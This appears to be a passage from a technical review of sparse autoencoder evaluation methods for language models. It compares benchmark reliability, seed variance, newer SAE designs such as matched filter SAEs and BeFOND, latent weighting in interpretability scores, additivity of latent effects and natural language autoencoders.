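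These thresholds account only for randomness in the test, but a design's score also changes when it is retrained with a different seed. For Vafaii and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs, the standard deviation across five training runs was 0.002 to 0.004 on the 113-dataset test with one latent. By the same formula, the scores of two designs trained once each would have to differ by about 0.008 to 0.016 to be distinguishable from seed variation.

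A test can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and checked whether the tests ranked the SAEs by how well their latents' directions matched those features. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn. It was worse at telling the better SAEs apart. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

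SCR and TPP did much worse. With ten latents deleted, the correlation was −0.03 for TPP and 0.65 for SCR. With 500 deleted, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even with ten deleted, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted, both scores also fell during the training of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Chanin recommends against using either test.

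SCR and TPP are two of the five tests that Matryoshka SAEs won. The wins on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing still support Karvonen and colleagues' conclusion that reconstruction predicts the other scores poorly, but the case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than the original count suggests.

Small design changes are especially hard to evaluate. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and calculated 34 scores for every run. Only seven of the scores differed between variants by reliably more than chance variation. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL and the 113-dataset probing test with one latent and with five. On the original probing test with one latent, a different variant won on each of the three seeds, so someone who trained each variant only once would have chosen a winner more or less at random.

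### Shaped SAEs and a baseline with equal training

Noroozi and colleagues tested two ideas on Gemma 2 2B. One is to train the SAE after removing activation directions that have little effect on the model's output. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the activation affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They then kept the 1,536 directions with the largest effects and dropped the other 768.

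The second idea is a new design, the *matched filter* SAE. It applies a learned linear map to the activation, uses the same set of directions to encode and decode the result, and maps it back:

u = Ax + a

zⱼ = ReLU(dⱼ · u), kept only for the k largest values

x̂ = B(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ) + b

In a TopK SAE, every latent has separate encoder and decoder directions. The new design ties the two through the maps A and B, which all latents share, so it has less freedom to fit the data. It also has no per-latent bias, so a latent can't rank among the k largest just because its bias is high.

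The main baselines at layer 12 are TopK SAEs released with SAEBench, which have the same width of 16K and the same number of active latents. Noroozi and colleagues used two checkpoints of each, one from after about 30 million training tokens and the final one from after 300 million. They also paired each of their SAEs with the 16K Gemma Scope SAE whose L0 was nearest:

| Active latents in the new SAE | Gemma Scope L0, layer 12 | Gemma Scope L0, layer 20 |
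|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41 | 38 |
| 80 | 82 | 71 |
| 160 | 176 | 139 |
| 320 | 445 | 294 |

At layer 20, the Gemma Scope SAEs have 5% to 13% fewer active latents than the new ones, which probably puts them at a slight disadvantage. In the last pair at layer 12, the Gemma Scope SAE has 39% more active latents than the new one.

The matched filter SAEs were more accurate than the available baselines on the original SAEBench probing test, at both layers and with either 40 or 80 active latents. Removing the low-effect directions first made a consistent difference in only one of these four settings. On the 113-dataset test, the gains over the baselines were marginal. A released Matryoshka SAE with 32K latents and an L0 of 40 did about as well as the matched filter SAEs at layer 12 and better at layer 20.

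The comparison with the early SAEBench checkpoint is the most informative part of the study because the two SAEs match in language model, layer, site, width, number of active latents and amount of training. The study also includes the final checkpoint, which had ten times as much training, so the new design's lead can't simply be due to an undertrained baseline. At layer 20, by contrast, every baseline differs from the new SAEs in training text and budget as well as design.

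Two things weaken the result. Noroozi and colleagues trained their SAEs on sequences of 128 tokens. The original probing test also uses texts of up to 128 tokens, so their SAEs may have an advantage over ones trained on longer texts. The gains also nearly disappeared on the test that Chanin found most reliable. A lead at both layers and both sparsity levels is unlikely to be pure noise, but it may be specific to the 36 classification tasks in the original test.

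With 40 active latents, the new SAE explained 91% of the variance at layer 12 and 86% at layer 20. Noroozi and colleagues give reconstruction figures only for their own SAEs, so it is unclear whether these SAEs, which scored better on probing, reconstruct activations less faithfully than the baselines.

For the SAEs trained after removing the low-effect directions, the loss recovered depends on whether the removed part is added back. At layer 12, again with 40 active latents, splicing in the SAE's output alone gave a loss recovered of 0.93. Removing the 768 directions without using an SAE gave 0.95, so most of the shortfall came from the removal. When Noroozi and colleagues added the removed part back exactly, the score rose to 0.99, higher than the 0.98 of the SAE trained on full activations. This comparison is uneven because the SAE trained on full activations had to reconstruct all 2,304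 dimensions, a third of which were supplied exactly to the other SAE's reconstruction.

### BeFOND and two kinds of baseline

Vafaii and colleagues used two sets of baselines to address the mismatch in training. The first set contains the matched BatchTopK SAEs described earlier and Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same whitened activations. They trained five seeds for each of these baselines and three for BeFOND. The second set contains the Gemma Scope SAEs, which they list separately at every available L0.

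BeFOND had a clear lead on RAVEL at every width, but its probing results were more mixed. The table gives probing accuracy with one latent on the 113-dataset test, using the L0 that Vafaii and colleagues selected for each BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAE.

| Design | 16K | 65K | 131K | 524K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.789 |
| BatchTopK | 0.767 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.773 |
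| Matryoshka | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.774 |
| Gemma Scope, highest L0 | 0.773 | 0.779 | 0.781 | 0.774 |
| L0 of that Gemma Scope SAE | 445 | 297 | 264 | 227 |

BeFOND leads the matched baselines by only 0.003 at a dictionary width of 16K, which is about the same as the variation between training runs. At 524K it leads by 0.015, far more than that variation. The comparison therefore supports a real advantage in wide dictionaries. It is less clear whether the advantage would last with more training, since many BatchTopK latents are still changing after 50 million tokens.

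The comparison also depends on which score is used. Accuracy depends on a single cutoff between positive and negative examples, while the area under the ROC curve measures how often a positive example ranks above a negative one. By the second measure, BatchTopK was ahead of BeFOND at the three smaller widths, with 0.798 to 0.781 at 16K. With five latents, all four designs had accuracies between 0.810 and 0.818 at every width.

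Gemma Scope's SAEs with the highest L0 scored slightly higher than BeFOND at 16K and 65K, but the gaps are too small to be reliable. BeFOND was clearly ahead only at 524K, a width that is unfavorable to Gemma Scope because its scores rise with L0 and the highest L0 released at 524K is about half the highest at 16K. Vafaii and colleagues chose a target L0 of 800 for BatchTopK at 524K. Part of the apparent plateau in Gemma Scope's scores at large widths may therefore reflect which SAEs DeepMind released.

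The paper's most striking claim is also about this width. After training on about 6 million tokens, BeFOND matched the accuracy of a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion, more than 1,000 times as many. But Gemma Scope SAEs with widths of 65K and 131K, trained on the same 8 billion tokens, score higher than the one in this comparison. The 6 million also excludes the 500 million tokens that Vafaii and colleagues used to calculate BeFOND's whitening statistics. Calculating these statistics takes much less compute than training on the same text, but it still requires running the language model on all of it.

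Equal token counts don't mean equal compute either. Since BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train, BatchTopK could process 600 to 700 million tokens in the time BeFOND needs for 50 million. These timings leave out the time spent running the language model, which is the same per token for both, so the ratio of total training times is smaller. Even so, BeFOND at 524K scored higher after 50 million tokens than any Gemma Scope SAE in the comparison, so it does learn from much less text.

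BeFOND and the matched filter SAEs can't be compared through their shared Gemma Scope baselines because they were tested differently. Noroozi and colleagues ran the original SAEBench test and averaged each latent over all the tokens in a text, while Vafaii and colleagues used only the last token and a different set of tasks. In Chanin's audit, the same Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.722 on the original test and 0.763 on the 113-dataset test. That difference is larger than any gap between designs in the table above.

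### Averages over latents

Comparisons can also change when some latents are given more weight than others. Automated interpretability scores usually come from a random sample of latents, but a few latents often account for much of the activity on each token. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sorted latents by their average share of the total coefficient on a token. A language model read a description of each latent and tried to rank three passages by how strongly they activated that latent. Guessing would get the full order right one time in six.

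Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The average difference is small, but it varies a lot between designs:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 58.0% |

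BatchTopK leads JumpReLU by eight percentage points averaged over all four quarters, but by less than three among the most dominant latents. A new BatchTopK SAE could therefore look much more interpretable than a released JumpReLU one mainly because of latents that contribute little. Zhang and Wang warn that the JumpReLU SAEs in their study had a high L0, which may explain why those SAEs' dominant latents were no worse than the others.

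The dominant latents also duplicated each other more. In the median SAE, they had 1.64 times their proportional share of latent pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" were rarely active on the same token, but adding either decoder direction to the activations changed the model's predictions in much the same way. An SAE can split one direction between latents for two contexts without raising L0 or the reconstruction error, so neither measure reveals the duplication.

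### Does FVU predict what latents do together?

Researchers often explain a prediction by deleting latents one at a time and adding up the effects. This works only if the effects are additive. Suppose deleting either of two latents alone lowers the score of the correct answer by 1. Adding the effects predicts that deleting both lowers it by 2, but the later layers might produce a drop of 3.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often such predictions fail. For each prompt, they took the 16 latents with the largest coefficients, deleted 384 subsets of them, and recorded the language model's response to each deletion. They fitted an additive model to 256 of the subsets and tested it on the other 128. The *additivity residual* is the share of the variation in the response that the additive model fails to predict.

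They then compared six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma 3 1B to see whether FVU indicates where the additive model goes wrong. They measured sign error, which is how often the additive model gets the direction of an effect wrong, and selection regret, which is how much worse its top-ranked subset is than the best one. The table gives rank correlations over 1,800 measurements for each behavior. The third behavior is completing sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John.

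| Behavior | FVU and sign error | Residual and sign error | FVU and selection regret | Residual and selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Mary and John | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The correlations with FVU are all close to zero, and the ones between FVU and sign error are slightly negative. They would be clearly positive if better reconstruction made combined effects easier to predict.

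The experiment's design makes this result less surprising. When Ma and colleagues deleted latents, they left the reconstruction error in the activation, so a poor reconstruction could not disturb the model directly. The experiment also covered only six SAEs, and the residual has an unfair advantage as a predictor because it comes from the same test subsets as the errors.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. In Gemma 3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the contributions of the 16 latents with 16 random mixtures that had the same sum, so the reconstruction and FVU were identical. But the additive model had a larger residual with the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 2% with the SAE's latents and 12% with the mixtures. The SAE's directions therefore had a property that reconstruction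 scores can't measure.

The additive model worked well for these deletions, with typical residuals between 1.5% and 8% at the main layers tested. It worked much less well for steering. When Ma and colleagues added different combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B, the model left 64% of the variation in accuracy on a harder version of MMLU unexplained. Including pairwise effects reduced this to 39%. Low residuals in one kind of experiment may therefore not carry over to another, so a new SAE intended for steering needs its own test.

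### Reconstructing activations from written descriptions

In May 2026, Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which replace the list of latents with ordinary text. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. The researchers train both with reinforcement learning, rewarding low squared error. An added penalty keeps the text from becoming a compact code that people can't read.

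Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so a description of one can't be checked directly. SAEs share this problem. The method uses reconstruction as a substitute for a direct check.

AI Beat (2026) reports that natural language autoencoders for Claude Haiku and Opus models reach an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes one for a Qwen model that reached 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's, and attributes the gap to training on a fifth as much data. These figures are on the same scale as explained variance for SAEs.

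The numbers look similar to those for SAEs, many of which explain 60% to 90% of the variance, but they aren't directly comparable, even though they share a definition. Most of the mismatches listed earlier also apply here, including the difference in language models. Claude's activations are not public, so outsiders can't measure how well an SAE would reconstruct them. Massive activations can also raise the explained variance of either method without improving the rest of the reconstruction.

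Text has no L0 to match either, but one can instead compare how much information passes through each bottleneck. Choosing 50 active latents out of 16,384 takes about 490 bits, plus whatever the coefficients require. A 100-token description would carry about 360 bits at a cross-entropy of 2.5 nats per token, which is typical of a small language model on ordinary text. The two bottlenecks could therefore be similar in size, but the result depends heavily on the length of the descriptions and the precision of the coefficients.

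The decoders differ even more. An SAE's decoder can only add up fixed directions, whereas the second language model can use everything it learned in training. Given the description "a travel guide to Lyon", it could reconstruct much of what activations on travel guides have in common, even if the description mentions none of it. A high score therefore shows that the second model can predict the activation from the description, but the description may still omit much of what the activation contains.

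For a fair comparison, researchers could take an open model with released SAEs and reconstruct the same activations with those SAEs and with the method being compared, leaving out the same tokens each time. They would then need to measure both the delta loss and the variance explained outside the dominant direction.

Such a test would still not show that the descriptions are accurate. In the earlier invented example, the direction specific to Lyon accounted for 4 of the activation's 100 units of squared length. If a description named Marseille instead, the reconstruction would contain a Marseille direction in place of Lyon's. If the two directions were perpendicular and equally strong, the squared error would be only 8 units out of 100, even though the description named the wrong city.
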